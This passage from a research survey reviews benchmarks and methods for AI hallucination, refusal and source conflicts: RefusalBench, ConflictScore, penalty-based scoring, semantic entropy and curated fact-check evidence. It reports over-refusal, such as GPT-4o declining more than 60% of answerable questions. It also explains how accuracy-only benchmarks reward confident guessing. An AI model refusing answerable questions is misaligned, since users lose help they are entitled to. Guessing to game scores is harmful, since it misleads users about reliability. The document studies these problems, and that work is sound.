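Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models decline to answer when the supplied text can't support an answer. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then used language models to introduce one of six flaws into the question or the text:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
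| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whom the text never names |
| False premise | The question is about a company's "Mars division", which does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives only two salaries |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

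Each flaw came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, so declining was wrong. For the other two, the model had to decline and identify the type of flaw by its code.

Among the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions with a single source text, with 73.0% correct refusals. On questions with ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 36.1%. These figures understate how often the models declined to answer, because a refusal that gave the wrong reason counted as a failure. Models often cited missing information when the problem was something else.

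A model can also look careful just by refusing often. On the questions with a single source text, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other, with a correlation of −0.78.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. Training made more difference for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, where preference alignment more than tripled the share of correct refusals compared with instruction tuning alone. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that developers can train models to decline selectively, although OLMo's scores remained low at every size.

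RefusalBench and RAMDocs score responses to ambiguous questions differently. A reply with the birth years of both Michael Jordans would be correct in RAMDocs, but in RefusalBench the correct response is to decline. Giving both years is probably more helpful to most users. Likewise, reporting both figures for the company's revenue and pointing out the contradiction gives the user more information than a bare refusal.

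### Finding conflicts that an answer leaves out

An answer can also pick one side without mentioning that the sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this. A language model splits an answer into individual claims, then labels whether each source document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

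Many earlier measures treat all the documents as one source, so a claim passes if any document supports it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an answer makes six claims that each have some support, so the answer would get a perfect score on such a measure. But documents also contradict four of the claims, so 67% of the claims are in conflict.

A second score measures how one-sided the disagreement is. For each claim, it is

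contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

averaged over all the claims in the answer. A claim that nine documents support and one contradicts gets 0.1, and an even split gets 0.5. Lower is better on both scores.

A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, which favors answers that acknowledge both sides. If some sources recommend a vaccine for everyone and others make an exception for people with severe allergies, the sources conflict on the claim "everyone should get it." Both groups support the claim "most people should get it, but those with severe allergies may be an exception."

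Liu and colleagues checked the labelling on 2,293 claims from existing datasets. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 97.7% of the claims that had none. It did worst on conflicts caused by ambiguity, detecting 84.2% of them. The researchers examined 50 errors and found that 28 came from wrong labels in the datasets.

A recent model can tell supporting and contradicting documents apart quite reliably when it checks them one at a time, but it may still fail to mention the conflict when it writes an answer. Liu and colleagues gave models conflicting documents on 100 subjects and asked for short reports. With a plain prompt, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 mini's reports were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out disagreements only lowered this to 50.2%, and the same instructions made Qwen3 32B's reports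 slightly worse.

The measure may explain part of this result. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the software may split this into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts, so a balanced report could get a bad score.

### Does pointing out a conflict improve the answer?

Liu and colleagues next tested whether a model answers more accurately after learning about the conflicts. They used the version of *TruthfulQA* with two options per question and gave each model ten documents from Google. In the feedback version, the model answered, checked its answer for conflicts and then answered again with the results in its prompt. For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt that simply told the model to pay attention to the evidence:

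| Model | Documents only | Instruction to weigh evidence | Conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Feedback improved all four models, but it beat the simple instruction by only about 1 to 2 points. Feedback also gave each model a second attempt, which may account for some of the gain.

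The gains came from questions where the check had found a conflict. Gemini had 221 such questions. Feedback corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right answers wrong. GPT-4.1 mini benefited less, with 16 corrections and 8 new errors among 250 questions.

One of the new errors was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The test's correct answer is that only importing and selling it are illegal. The model first chose this answer but switched after the feedback because several official-looking documents supported the other option. ConflictScore weights every document equally, so it can alert a model to a disagreement but can't identify the better source. When the researchers had gpt-oss-20b judge the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, its score rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

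### Why guessing pays

A model may answer despite being uncertain because its training and testing reward it for answering. The hallucination bound explains why pretraining leaves a model uncertain about rare facts, but not why later training fails to teach it to express that uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute that failure to tests that give credit only for right answers.

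Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0, guessing gets p points on average and "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score even when the question asks for someone's birthday, where p may be 1/365. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

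p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it earns nothing on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.

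A system can use the same rule to decide whether to pick one of two competing claims. In the earlier example, one good source gives 1889 and three weaker ones give 1899. If the weaker sources are independent, the probability of 1889 is about 73%, which is slightly too low for a system facing a 3-point penalty to answer, so it should decline. If they are copies of one text, the probability is about 86% and the system should answer 1889.

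The right threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. They also accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is a simplification. The rule has no separate score for a reply that gives both claims and explains why they differ.

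### Has anyone adopted such scoring?

At least one developer has reported a score that penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is even slightly above 50%.

Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would change some comparisons a lot. In OpenAI's *SimpleQA* comparison, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with this penalty o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both.

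Most of the best-known AI tests still don't penalize wrong answers. OpenAI reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. Some human exams have penalized wrong answers for years, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

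Candidates in those exams know the penalty in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want tests for language models to state it in the prompt too. They tried this with four models on *SimpleQA*'s 4,326 questions. Announcing a 1-point penalty raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they were still answering too often.

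### Asking the same question more than once

A system can estimate its confidence by answering a question several times and comparing the answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is an influential version of this idea. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "1889" and "the year 1889" count as the same answer, then calculates

H = −Σ P(meaning) log P(meaning)

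If five of ten answers are 1889 and five are 1899, the entropy H is log 2, or about 0.69, which indicates that the model is unsure. If all ten are 1899, H is 0, and the method would treat the false year as a confident answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check with the same four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows the results without and with the check. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point:

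| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one-third for Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of right answers for all four, so a developer judged only on accuracy would have reason not to use it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

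The remaining errors were ones that a model made twice. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and picks a date at random, the chance that it picks the same date again is 1 in 365, so asking twice will almost always catch the guess. But if it has learned a wrong date and gives it 90% of the time, it will give that date both times in 81% of cases. Repeated sampling therefore works best when the model lacks a fact, and worst when many pages in its training text or search results have copied the same mistake.

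### Borrowing a fact-checker's judgement

Another option is to give the model evidence that people have already checked. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study, led by Matthew DeVerna, of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models rated more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. They had to match PolitiFact's choice from six labels, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

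The study measured performance by macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision P (how often the model was right when it used the label) with recall R (how many of the claims with that label it found):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common.

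Using only stored knowledge, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the models the most relevant summaries for each claim. The best combination scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

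The researchers conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. But the summaries came from PolitiFact, whose ratings also served as the right answers. The test therefore shows that models can find and apply PolitiFact's judgement, not that they can reach a sound one from conflicting evidence. This method lets PolitiFact's editors decide what counts as true, so a developer who used a different fact-checker might get different verdicts.

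That may be a good trade for a developer who trusts the editors, because their reasoning is public and people can challenge it. But it only works for claims that someone has already checked. Stanford warns performance could be worse on breaking news, since most of the claims in the study were older. Political claims also recur with small changes. A statement that unemployment has fallen by two points may be true one year and false the next, so the search has to return the fact-check for the right year.
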